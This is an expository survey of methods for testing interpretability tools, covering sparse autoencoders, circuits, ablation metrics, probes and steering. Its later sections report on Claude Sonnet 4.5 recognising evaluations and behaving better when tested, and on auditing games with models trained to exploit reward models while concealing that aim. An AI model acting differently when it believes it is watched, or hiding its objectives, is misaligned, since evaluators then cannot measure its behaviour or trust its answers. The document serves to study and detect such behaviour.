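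Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. An autoencoder has an encoder, which determines which features are active on a given text, and a decoder, which holds the dictionary of directions. The researchers froze one or the other at random values and trained the rest on activations from Gemma-2 2B. This made reconstruction worse. At the same sparsity, a normal autoencoder explained 85% of the variation in the activations, compared with 58% with a frozen decoder and 60% with a frozen encoder. Other scores changed much less. One test measures how well a concept, such as the language of a text, can be identified from the single feature that best indicates it. The normal autoencoder and the one with a frozen decoder both scored 0.70, and the one with a frozen encoder scored 0.65,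 where guessing would give 0.50. With more than 70,000 features to choose from, some will match almost any concept by luck.

They also tested causal editing, which changes some features so that the model places Paris in Japan but still has Parisians speaking French. The normal autoencoder scored 0.72–0.74, and the frozen versions scored roughly 0.6. The paper's claim that random baselines "match" trained autoencoders therefore depends mostly on a third version, which did as well as the normal one or better. Its dictionary directions could move during training, but only within about 37 degrees of their random starting points. This restriction is weaker than it sounds, because in a space with 2,304 dimensions nearly all directions are almost perpendicular to any given one, and tilting a direction by 37 degrees can give it a cosine similarity of 0.6 with any of those (1 would mean identical).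 The fully frozen versions are the fairer test because the third version's features were partly learned.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial activations, each the sum of about 20 features from a known set of 3,200. They gave the autoencoders the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variation. Three of them found only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones, and the fourth (TopK, which allows a fixed number of active features per input) found 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK found 99.9% of them, while another type explained 67% of the variation but found only three features. Many researchers would have considered 67% a reasonably good score, and nobody could have told from it alone that the autoencoder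 had missed almost every feature.

### Mappings that are flexible enough to fit anything

Interchange interventions, which swap a variable between two runs of a model and check whether the answer changes as predicted, are a much more demanding test. They depend on a mapping that specifies where in the activation the variable is. Distributed alignment search (DAS), the usual way to find one, only considers linear mappings, which amount to rotating the activation and picking out some of the resulting numbers. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the mapping can be any reversible function φ. The researcher converts the activation with φ, swaps some of the numbers, and converts the result back:

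new activation = φ⁻¹(swap(φ(old activation)))

They proved that, under certain assumptions, a perfect mapping always exists between a network that solves a task and any algorithm that solves it. The main assumptions are that no layer loses information about the input, and that for every possible answer, each layer has some activation that would produce it. Roughly, each activation then identifies its input, so a sufficiently complicated mapping can do the computation that the explanation attributes to the network, by working out what the algorithm would answer after the swap and choosing an activation that makes the network give the same answer.

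Sutter and colleagues also tested whether such a mapping can be found in practice, since a proof that one exists does not show this. They used the indirect object identification task and an algorithm with one internal variable, which records the order of the two names. With a flexible mapping, interventions on Pythia models with random weights had the predicted effect 100% of the time, although those models cannot do the task. In one model, the interventions had a near-perfect success rate from the start of training, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps.

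The result did not always hold in practice. A separate task presents two pairs of inputs and asks whether both pairs contain equal inputs or both contain unequal ones. On this task, one of the three algorithms stayed at around 50% with every type of mapping. Sutter and colleagues think their flexible mapping was still not flexible enough for that algorithm.

Two controls catch this failure, besides running the test on a random network. One is to test the mapping on names that did not appear in training. The flexible mapping worked on unseen sentences but scored poorly when they contained only new names. The other is to allow only linear mappings, whose scores rose during the model's training roughly in line with its ability to do the task. But a linear mapping may miss a variable that the model uses if the model does not store it linearly. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma in their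 paper's title, and say they know of no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow. The same question applies to the competition entry that outscored DAS by adding non-linear functions.

### Circuits that the search creates

In 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers in which most weights are zero, so that each part connects to only a few others. They then used an optimisation procedure called pruning to find a small set of nodes, or circuit, that can do a narrow task while every other node is held at its average value. The resulting circuits were readable. A researcher who replicated the work confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits than ordinary ones, then tested whether the circuits matched what the models do.

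The replication used three tasks on models trained on simple stories. In the first, a model must continue a sentence about Rita or Leo with "she" or "he". In the second, it completes sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him" or "her", to match the person named first. The third is to decide whether a sentence ends in a question mark or a full stop.

One test used a nonsense version of the pronoun task, in which the right continuation was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The model had no reason to have learned this, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate. The real pronoun task needed only about 10 nodes, so the nonsense task was harder, but a method that only finds existing mechanisms should not have found a circuit for it.

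Circuits for the real tasks also differed from the model in ways that would mislead anyone who read them as descriptions of it. In the full model, one attention head concentrated on the name when the model chose a pronoun. In the pruned circuit, the same head spread its attention evenly over the sentence. It could do this because pruning had removed everything from the head except the parts that respond to names, so the other words contributed little. Another node was active on men's names in the full model but on women's names in the circuit.

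These errors led to wrong predictions on new sentences. The researcher pruned the model for the "him or her" task using only sentences in which the two people had different genders. A circuit can get these right by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. The two rules give different answers when both people have the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of those same-gender sentences, so it could not have been relying on the second rule. Out of 100 pruning runs, 77 found a circuit that did well on the original sentences, but many of these circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero on the same-gender ones.

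Pruning selects for small circuits that do the task, but such a circuit need not work the way the model does. Removing thousands of nodes also changes the conditions under which the rest operate. Transformers rescale their activations to a standard size before producing an output (a step called layer normalisation). When pruning leaves only a faint signal for the right answer, this step can amplify it until it determines the output. Fixing the amount of rescaling at the full model's values made the circuits much larger. It also made them generalise better to same-gender sentences in one model but worse in another, so it does not fully solve the problem. More reliable checks are to prune for a nonsense task, compare each node's activity in the circuit and in the model, and test on inputs where rival circuits would give different answers.

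The criticism applies to the pruning method, not to training sparse models in general. It may also exaggerate the problem in the original work, because the replication set pruned nodes to zero instead of to their averages. The researcher chose zero because it gave smaller circuits, but later suspected that averages would have given more faithful ones.

### Scores that depend on the ablation

Researchers who test a circuit have to decide whether to disable whole components or single connections, what to replace the activations with, and whether to do this at every position in the text or only at some. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) studes how much these choices matter. It compares seven earlier studies and finds that no two made all the same choices.

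They then retested the best-known circuit in a language model, which performs indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. Its discoverers had reported that it recovered 87% of the model's preference for the right name. Disabling connections instead of components gave higher scores, and replacing activations with those from another prompt instead of an average gave lower ones. Disabling everything outside the circuit at every position also lowered the scores. Depending on the combination of these choices, the same circuit scored above 100% or below 0%. The combination closest to the discoverers' claim, which disables connections and takes positions into account, gave a median well above 100%.

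The score also depended on whether preferences were averaged before or after dividing the circuit's by the model's. Suppose the full model prefers the right name by 4.0 on one prompt and 1.0 on another, and the circuit prefers it by 3.0 and 2.0. Averaging first gives 100%, but dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average to about 138%. The circuit's discoverers averaged first. On single prompts the circuit's scores varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of per cent, so a good average hid many prompts on which the circuit did not behave like the model.

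Some of this disagreement arises because the tests measure different things. Miller and colleagues showed this with a tiny transformer that researchers had built, not trained, to run a known program. The program reports the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One connection carries only information about position, which is the same for every input, so replacing its activation with one from another input changes nothing, and the connection does not appear to be part of the circuit. Setting the activation to zero destroys the position information, which makes the connection appear essential. Earlier researchers had tested three circuit-finding methods by swapping activations between inputs, but had scored them against the correct circuit for zeroing, and all three seemed to fall short. When Miller and colleagues adapted the methods to work on connections and scored them against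 the correct circuit for swapping, all three were perfect.

The control here is to state exactly what the circuit is supposed to do and choose an ablation to match. In GPT-2, for example, zeroing activations also tests the mechanism that makes the model predict a name at all, while replacing them with their average over similar prompts leaves that mechanism in place and tests only the choice between names. A circuit that scores well under only one of several equally suitable ablations deserves less trust.

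### Models that compensate for missing parts

Ablation can also mislead because the rest of the model may respond to the damage. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) compared two measures of a layer's importance in a language model with 7 billion parameters. The first is the layer's direct effect, meaning how much its own output raises the score of the model's answer, and the second is how far that score falls when the layer is ablated. The fall was usually smaller than the direct effect, although it should have been at least as large, since later layers may also depend on the missing output. Removing one attention layer often caused a later one to contribute more, which made up part of the loss.

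Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same thing for single attention heads in several families of models on ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next word, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the model has repaired 0.3. The amount of repair varied greatly from word to word, and sometimes the model did better without the head. Possibly 30% of the repair came from layer normalisation. Removing a head tends to shrink the total activation, and the normalisation then enlarges what is left.

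Some of the remaining repair comes from heads that normally suppress the answer. In GPT-2's circuit for indirect object identification, three heads copy the right name to the output and two others partly suppress it. When the copying heads are removed, the suppressing heads have less to suppress. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the repair in that circuit to those two heads.

Because of self-repair, the claim that a component does not matter can pass an ablation test and still be false. Researchers can guard against this by also measuring the component's direct effect, or by holding all later components at their original values while they remove it. Neither method gives a single true figure for importance, because a head can contribute to the output even when the model can compensate for its removal. Researchers should therefore specify which sense of importance they mean.

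### Do better tests solve the problem?

Defenders of these methods can reply, with good reason, that each failure above is a fault of a particular test, and that researchers found it by applying a stronger one. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current evaluations, not of sparse autoencoders. Researchers who break models down into their component computations have also begun to remove random subsets of the supposedly unimportant parts, or subsets chosen to make the explanation fail, instead of removing all of those parts at once. A circuit that works only because the effects of the removed parts happen to cancel out should fail such a test.

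Random controls also take little compute. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes running each analysis on the trained network and on a set of randomised ones, and reporting a finding only if the trained network stands out. Twenty randomised networks are enough for conventional statistical significance, since the smallest possible p-value is then 1/21, just under 0.05. For probes, the paper reports that this eliminates some false discoveries and makes many of the remaining effects much smaller. However, an explanation that scores well on a random network may still be correct. Heap and colleagues point out that such a network still does something simple, like preserving which word it was given, and an autoencoder may be describing that correctly.

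Even after a method has passed these controls, several incompatible explanations may fit the same trained network equally well, and all of them may fit it better than they fit a random one. Large networks often contain more than one pathway that is sufficient for a behaviour, so a circuit can be a real part of the model without being the only mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends trying more varied interventions, which may separate the candidates, and reporting all the explanations that still fit. It adds that practical benchmarks need random controls too, because a tool can seem useful by chance.

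Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, set out three standards for explanations. An explanation should be falsifiable, meaning that some experiment could prove it wrong. It should be reproducible, meaning that researchers find the same mechanism in repeated runs and on different kinds of input. It should also be predictive, meaning that researchers can use it to predict what the model will do in new conditions. Their example is a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish as masculine. Suppose every doctor in its training data is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that makes the translation masculine could then be detecting doctors, which would be a bias, or men, which would not. Both explanations fit the familiar data, so researchers can only tell which is right by testing their predictions on new cases, such as female doctors.

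Lee and colleagues rated four families of methods against these standards. Concept bottleneck models are networks built to reach their answers through concepts that experts have labelled. Attention maps show which words in a text a model uses as it processes it.

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
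| Attention maps | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

None of the four methods meets all three standards. The ratings are judgements in a position paper, not results from a common experiment, though evidence supports some of them. Sparse autoencoders get a "no" for reproducibility partly because their features depend on the training data. For example, a refusal feature that researchers found using chat conversations did not carry over to ordinary web text. Lee and colleagues did not rate circuits or interchange interventions, which involve more specific claims about mechanisms than any method in the table.

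## How well do the tools do at classifying and steering, compared with simpler methods?

Researchers can test a tool on a practical task without agreeing on what a correct explanation of the model would look like. They need labelled examples or a judge, and a simpler method for comparison. In most of these comparisons, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have done badly, and simple probes and plain prompting have done well. A tool's rank on one practical task has also been a poor predictor of its rank on another.

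### Scoring a probe and a steering vector

To test a probe, researchers split labelled texts into three sets. They fit the probe on the first, use the second to choose settings such as the number of features, and score the chosen version on the third. The usual score is the AUC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve:

AUC = probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one

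A probe's AUC is the fraction of pairs, each made of one dangerous and one harmless request, in which the dangerous request gets the higher score. Four dangerous requests and five harmless ones make 20 pairs, so if the dangerous request scores higher in 18 of them, the AUC is 0.9. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC doesn't depend on the alarm threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing probes, but it can make a monitor for rare events look better than it is. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, and a threshold catches 90% of the dangerous requests while flagging 1% of the harmless ones, only about 8% of the alarms will be real.

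To test a steering vector, researchers add it to the activations while the model answers an ordinary instruction, then check whether the intended concept appears in the answer. A strong push may put the concept into every sentence and ruin the answer. AxBench, a benchmark discussed below, therefore has another language model grade each answer 0, 1 or 2 on three things: whether it includes the concept, whether it follows the instruction, and whether it is fluent. The harmonic mean combines the grades:

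score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Grades of 1, 2 and 2 give an overall score of 1.5. A zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero, so a model that only repeats "Golden Gate Bridge" gets no credit for mentioning the bridge.

A tool's score at classifying or steering means little without a baseline, and the comparison is fair only if the baseline gets the same data and as much effort as the tool. It is easy to make an unfair comparison, as the history of one well-known success shows.

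### Classifying professions without relying on gender

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) introduced a method called SHIFT, which lets a person edit what a classifier depends on. The experiment uses short professional biographies. The training set contains only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier can get every example right by learning gender instead of profession. The test set has equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. An ordinary classifier trained on the activations of a small language model mostly learned gender. On the test set, its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time and their profession 61.9% of the time.

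SHIFT starts by finding the SAE features that contribute to the classifier's answers, of which there were 67 in this case. A person then looks at the texts that activate each feature and decides whether it is relevant to the task. The researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant, including features that promote words associated with women, and set those to zero. This raised accuracy on profession to 88.5%. Retraining the classifier on the same biased data, with the features still removed, raised accuracy to 93.1% and lowered the match with gender to 52.0%, where 50% is ideal. SHIFT therefore did as well as a classifier trained on balanced data, which scored 93.0%, even though SHIFT's training data included no male nurses.

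The researchers compared SHIFT with a method that classifies texts by their similarity to a list of named concepts. That method reached 83.3% accuracy. They also tried single neurons in place of SAE features, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of the neurons. Even when they used the balanced data to choose which 55 neurons to remove, accuracy was only 75.5%.

One of SHIFT's developers later learned of a much simpler baseline that does about as well: deleting the gendered words from the biographies before training the classifier. Deleting words wouldn't help with many other biases, but SHIFT might not either. The developer worries that SHIFT amounts to an elaborate way of deleting words, and will keep worrying until somebody finds a task on which deletion fails and SHIFT succeeds. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) repeated the profession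 test on three language models with a new method, which did about as well as SHIFT. The paper did not compare either method with word deletion.

SHIFT's causal evidence still holds despite the baseline. Removing the 55 features stopped the classifier from relying on gender, so those features carried that information. But given the baseline, the score of 93.1% is no longer evidence that reaching it required looking inside the model.

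Collecting some biographies of male nurses and female professors would be even simpler, but this is not allowed because the test represents problems where no such data exist. For example, if human overseers approve of whatever behaviour looks good to them, their ratings cannot distinguish a model that behaves well from one that has learned to please them. Whether a baseline is fair therefore depends partly on which real problem the test represents.

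### SAE probes on 113 datasets

A method can do well on a single task by luck. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 classification datasets, with tasks ranging from whether a headline made the front page to whether one sentence follows logically from another. They recorded Gemma-2-9B's activations on the last token of each example. Their SAE probes used only the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the two classes. The baselines applied logistic regression (the standard linear probe) and four other common classifiers to the raw activations.

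Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAE probes to help when training data were poor. If a few features correspond to the concept, a probe limited to those features has fewer ways to fit coincidental patterns in the data.

For each dataset, the researchers chose the method with the best validation score and then measured its score on the test set. They did this with and without SAE probes among the options. Choosing by validation score kept them from crediting SAE probes that did best on a test set by chance, which could have happened if they had trained probes on many SAEs and reported the best test result. With plenty of balanced data, they chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and including SAE probes made the average test score slightly worse. SAE probes also did not help on average when the researchers cut the training set to as few as two examples or made one class rare. In direct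 comparisons with logistic regression, SAE probes did not help when the researchers flipped up to half of the labels or changed the kind of text between training and testing.

A feature for the phrase "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it was not active at all on the French phrase. Someone reading the feature's label, "mentions of living rooms", would not have guessed this.

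An earlier Anthropic study found a small advantage for SAE probes on one dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar advantage and showed that much of it came from a weak baseline. On single-token activations, SAE probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. Anthropic's version took each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, which raised the win rate to 19.6% on 60 of the datasets, but the baseline still used only the last token. When the researchers let the baseline combine information from the whole text too, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%.

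SAE features helped Kantamneni and colleagues find problems in their data. One feature that responded to ungrammatical text did not match many of the labels in an established grammar dataset. When three language models voted on 1,000 of the dataset's sentences, they judged 25% of the labels to be wrong. Another feature, for full stops, separated human from AI-written text because the AI texts were more likely to end with a full stop. The researchers then found that ordinary logistic regression could also expose both problems, though SAEs are more convenient because public websites already provide labels for their features.

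They also tested eight SAE designs published between 2023 and 2024. Many of the newer designs had been built to improve reconstruction. They looked slightly better for probing, but the difference was not statistically significant. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* suggests that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for performance on the tasks people care about.

### Detecting harmful requests

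In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar comparison on one safety task, recognising when a user wants help with something harmful. The label depends on what the user wants, so a request counts as harmful even if a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training) gets the model to comply.

They trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from different sources, with different jailbreaks. To make the task harder, they wrapped harmful text in harmless instructions. For example, a prompt might ask how many words a dangerous request contains, which is harmless even though the prompt includes every dangerous word. In the final test, they used wrappers that were not in the training data, such as asking the model to repeat the text in capitals.

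A linear probe on the raw activations had an AUC of 1.0 on the training data and over 0.999 on the new kinds of prompt. The best single SAE feature could not fit the training data well. A probe on about 20 SAE features fit it well and also handled new prompts of the same kind, but it was distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new kinds. The researchers had expected it to do better there. They suspected that the SAEs had seen too little chat data, but training them further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

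Smith and colleagues found part of the reason by training a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations. This probe was almost as good on familiar prompts, but its AUC on unfamiliar ones was about 0.04–0.05 lower, so the reconstructions had lost some information that mattered for generalising. They also list other possible reasons. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would not give a good short list of features. Or the features may represent misleading patterns in the data just as clearly as the real signal.

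The comparison was slightly unfair to the SAEs because the linear probe was trained on data that the researchers had used an SAE to clean. In an early version of the data, only the harmless prompts included questions. The researchers noticed this because an SAE feature for question marks was one of the best at separating the two classes, and they fixed the problem before training either kind of probe. The team still decided to give SAE research a lower priority, based on this comparison and several similar results from other groups.

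A near-perfect AUC on unfamiliar jailbreaks is good evidence that the linear probe will keep working as a monitor. As with any probe, though, a high AUC is not good evidence that the model itself uses the direction the probe found.

### Detecting and steering the same concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested concept detection and steering side by side. For each of two layers in two Gemma models, the researchers took 500 concepts from a public list of labels for SAE features. They had a language model write texts with and without each concept, and gave the supervised methods 144 labelled examples per concept. The detection test included hard negatives, which are texts that use a related word in a different sense. For steering, they ran each method at 14 strengths on five instructions, then scored the best strength for each concept on five other instructions.

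The table gives average scores for some of the methods. The detection score is an AUC, and the steering score is the harmonic mean described above, which ranges from 0 to 2.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
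| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |

The mean difference is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains one direction for both detection and steering. LoRA is a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights. For detection, "prompting" means asking a language model whether the text contains the concept.

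The top three detection methods are statistically tied, but their steering scores range from 0.098 to 0.543. The linear probe ranked second at detection but second from last among the twelve methods Wu and colleagues tested for steering. Prompting steered best by a wide margin, especially on the larger Gemma model, where it scored over 1.07.

Choosing SAE features with labelled examples, instead of by the features' original labels, raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, so the original labels were often a bad guide to what the features respond to. It also lowered the steering score slightly. A feature that is active whenever a text mentions a concept does not necessarily make the model write about that concept.

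A baseline that counts words and uses no activations scored 0.914 on detection, nearly as high as the better SAE version. Wu and colleagues point out that this baseline exploits statistical quirks of text written by language models. A method can therefore score high on detection in this benchmark without finding anything deep in the model.

### Do SAEs steer better with better features?

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov responded to results like this in *SAEs Are Good for Steering If You Select the Right Features* (2025). Researchers usually label a feature by the input texts that activate it, but they argue that features for steering should be chosen by their effect on the model's output. AxBench's two SAE rows are consistent with this argument, since better selection by input did not improve steering.

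Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tried a version of this on Gemma-2-9B. They took posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball", and measured how well each SAE feature's activity predicted each tag. They discarded rare tags, used the output score from Arad, Mueller and Belinkov to discard features with little effect on the output, and kept the 50 best matches. Steering with these features scored far better than SAE steering did in AxBench and, on several forums, roughly matched AxBench's figure for LoRA, but it still scored below prompting.

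Most of the improvement remained when Jørgensen and Hansen left out the output score, which suggests that the gain came mainly from dealing with inaccurate labels. The result surprised them, because a feature that predicts a topic doesn't necessarily cause the model to write about it.

Their comparison with LoRA is also indirect, because the LoRA figure comes from AxBench's concepts and the SAE figure comes from the 50 topics that best matched some feature. Prompting also scored higher on those topics than on AxBench's concepts, probably because the labels were simpler. The result shows that some SAE features steer well, but not that someone who needs to steer towards a particular concept will find a feature for it. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with features as controlled damage to the model, and expect it to be more useful for checking a feature's label than in a product.

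Results also vary with what is being steered. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared mean-difference vectors with prompting on 50 behaviours, using Llama 3.1 8B. Steering scored slightly higher than prompting on personality traits (90.8 out of 100 against 87.9) and on unwanted behaviours such as sycophancy (71.3 against 69.4), but much lower on imitating public figures (51.4 against 89.1). Coherence averaged 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, found that prompting did better than interventions on activations, which often made the text less coherent. In their tests on simple topics like coffee and chess, the logit lens did better than the other interpretability methods, including SAEs and probes. The logit lens translates an activation directly into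 scores for words in the model's vocabulary.

Bas and Novak also checked whether the distance between a vector's positive and negative examples predicts how well the vector steers. Across the 50 behaviours, the correlation was −0.045, effectively zero.

### Why the best probe can be a poor steering vector

AxBench compared a few fixed directions, each at whatever strength suited it. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, instead studied a continuous range of directions between a good probe and the mean difference. The direction *w* depends on one number, λ:

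*w*(λ) ∝ (Σ + λ*I*)⁻¹ Δμ

Δμ is the mean difference, Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the activations vary within each class, and *I* is the identity matrix. When λ is small, the formula gives less weight to parts of the activation that vary a lot within a class, which are unreliable for telling the classes apart. When λ is very large, the variation no longer matters and *w* points along the mean difference.

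Suppose an activation has only two numbers, and true statements exceed false ones by an average of 3 on the first and 1 on the second. Within each class, the two numbers vary independently, with variances of 9 and 1. With λ = 0, the weights are 3/9 and 1/1, so the second number counts three times as much as the first. With λ = 5, the average of the two variances, the weights are 3/14 and 1/6, which are nearly equal. With a very large λ, the direction approaches the mean difference, and the first number counts three times as much as the second. If the numbers are normally distributed, the λ = 0 direction classifies better, with an AUC of 0.84 compared with 0.78 for the mean difference. But adding the λ = 0 direction to an activation would move it mostly along the second number, while true and false statements differ mostly along the first.

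Sadeghi and Becker tested this on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, using two concepts, truthfulness and positive sentiment. Because a vector can look better at steering simply by disturbing the model more, they measured how much each vector changed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences and compared all the vectors at the same amount of change.

In all six combinations of model and concept, probing worked best when λ was close to the average variance, with AUCs of 0.96–0.98, compared with 0.60–0.89 for the mean difference. Steering worked best when λ was between 10 and 316 times the average variance, which gives a direction much closer to the mean difference. When the researchers repeated the test at ten depths in each model, the best λ for steering was at least as large as the best λ for probing in 59 of 60 combinations of model, concept and depth.

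How much this matters depends on the concept. For truthfulness, a direction close to the best probe had only 21–64% of the mean difference's effect on the model's preference for true answers. One reason is that directions near the best probe have a cosine similarity of only 0.25–0.46 with the mean difference, so most of the push goes in other directions. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and a direction between them did 27–56% better than the mean difference on new data. But that gain disappeared in two of the three models when the researchers used the same texts for probing and steering. So the evidence that the best directions for classifying and steering differ is much stronger than the evidence that any particular direction steers best.

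Probes also transferred between models more reliably than steering with the mean difference. The researchers used neutral text to fit a linear map from one model's activations to another's. After the transfer, probes kept 81–91% of their above-chance AUC, while the mean difference kept 44–93% of its steering effect. Part of that loss may come from the map.

In a third experiment, they steered the models towards admitting that they did not know the answer to a factual question. Steering raised the share of wrong answers that turned into "I don't know" by 18 to 44 percentage points when the wrong answers varied on repeated asking, but by only 2 to 5 points when they were consistent. A random direction with the same side effect raised the share by 1 to 9 points on the inconsistent answers, so some of the change comes from disturbing the model in any direction. Here, too, the results of the two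 tasks did not conflict in every model, since in Qwen and Gemma the probe direction produced about as many admissions as the mean difference.

All these results concern single directions, and the steering scores for truthfulness and sentiment measure a shift in preference that may be too small to change the answer. The results still give a practical reason to test a probe's direction before steering with it. They also make it harder to call a tool "useful" in general, because the same formula works better for monitoring at one setting and better for control at another.

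### Steering against evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Prompting beats steering on most of these benchmarks, but some problems are hard to solve with a prompt. One arose in 2025, when Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. According to Google DeepMind, the rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had dropped to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action when it did. The tests no longer measured how the model would behave when it did not think it was being tested.

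Anthropic's researchers looked for directions in the activations related to evaluation awareness. Hua explains in *Tim Hua's Shortform* that they used both SAE features and pairs of contrasting prompts, for example one saying a scenario is fictional and one saying it is real. When the researchers subtracted an evaluation-awareness vector while the model took the tests, the measured rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%. Google DeepMind reports that the best vector came from a single pair of prompts and that SAEs did no better, although its own team would have predicted that SAEs would help with such an abstract concept.

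The 8% figure does not apply to every test. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that suppressing these representations made the model much less likely to mention being tested, but raised misaligned behaviour only in some cases. The figure also does not estimate how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves in ordinary use, because the scenarios are contrived and nobody uses the steered model.

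This result was valuable in practice because it showed that a score of 0% was not enough to establish that the model was safe. The researchers learned this without understanding how the model recognises a test. The result also supports the causal claim that changing the activations along this direction changes what the model says about being tested and sometimes what it does.

We can learn much less from the result about why behaviour changed. The obvious explanation is that the model behaved well because it recognised the test, and stopped behaving well when the vector weakened that recognition. But the vector might also contain something related to misalignment, in which case subtracting it could produce bad behaviour that the unsteered model would never show. Google DeepMind doubts that this happened here but calls it an important confounder to check. A single pair of prompts differs in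 many ways besides the intended one, so the vector's name is weak evidence of what it contains.

More realistic tests would help to separate the two explanations. If recognising the test was holding back bad behaviour, an unsteered model should also behave worse in a scenario that it takes for real. Such scenarios are hard to build, partly because the model can detect text written by a language model. Later evidence suggests that a model can become more aware of tests without much change in its behaviour. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this has so far had only modest effects on what it does.

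## Do interpretability tools help auditors find hidden behaviours planted in a model?

In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have an unwanted behaviour and to keep quiet about it, and a second team tries to find the behaviour without knowing what it is. Researchers call the trained model a model organism. Because the first team knows what it planted, it can check the second team's answer. By contrast, when Anthropic's researchers weakened evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, they could not fully check their explanation of what followed, because nobody knew for certain why the model had been behaving well. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes auditing games as a way to measure a tool's uplift.

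An auditing game tests whether a tool helps with a practical task, but not whether the tool is faithful to the model. Researchers train a behaviour into the model and compare the auditor's answer with what they trained. They do not know which activations carry the behaviour or what computation triggers it, so an auditor can win without explaining the mechanism. A tool can also describe an activation accurately without helping the auditor find the behaviour.

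### The 2025 game

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the first large game of this kind (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025). Their model's secret aim was to get high scores from reward models, which developers train to imitate human ratings and then use to train chatbots. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues later rebuilt it on a Llama model, using the same three stages of training (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, 2025). In the first stage, the model learns from synthetic documents about 52 invented flaws in reward models, such as rewarding chocolate in recipes and unnecessary decimal places. The second stage trains it to exploit most of those flaws in conversation, and the third trains it to resist questions about its aim. Pursuing the aim also involves hiding it, because one of the invented flaws is that reward models give very low scores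 to answers that admit to problems in training.

The replica also exploited five flaws that the researchers had left out of the second stage. This suggests that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models, not just a list of habits. An auditor of such a model has to find both the habits and the aim that connects them.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams that investigated the original model found its hidden objective. Four teams are too few to separate the value of a tool from the skill of the people using it, and people can't repeat the audit once they know the hidden objective.

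AI agents can replay the auditing game as often as researchers like. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) reports that an agent with chat access, interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data solved the game in 13% of attempts. In one attempt, the agent guessed from the interpretability output that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by chatting with the model. Agents tended to fixate on their first hypotheses, so the researchers ran many in parallel and pooled the findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. They concluded that the interpretability tools and the data search were both key to winning. However, they had developed the agent on the same game they used to test it, so the result may not carry over to other models.

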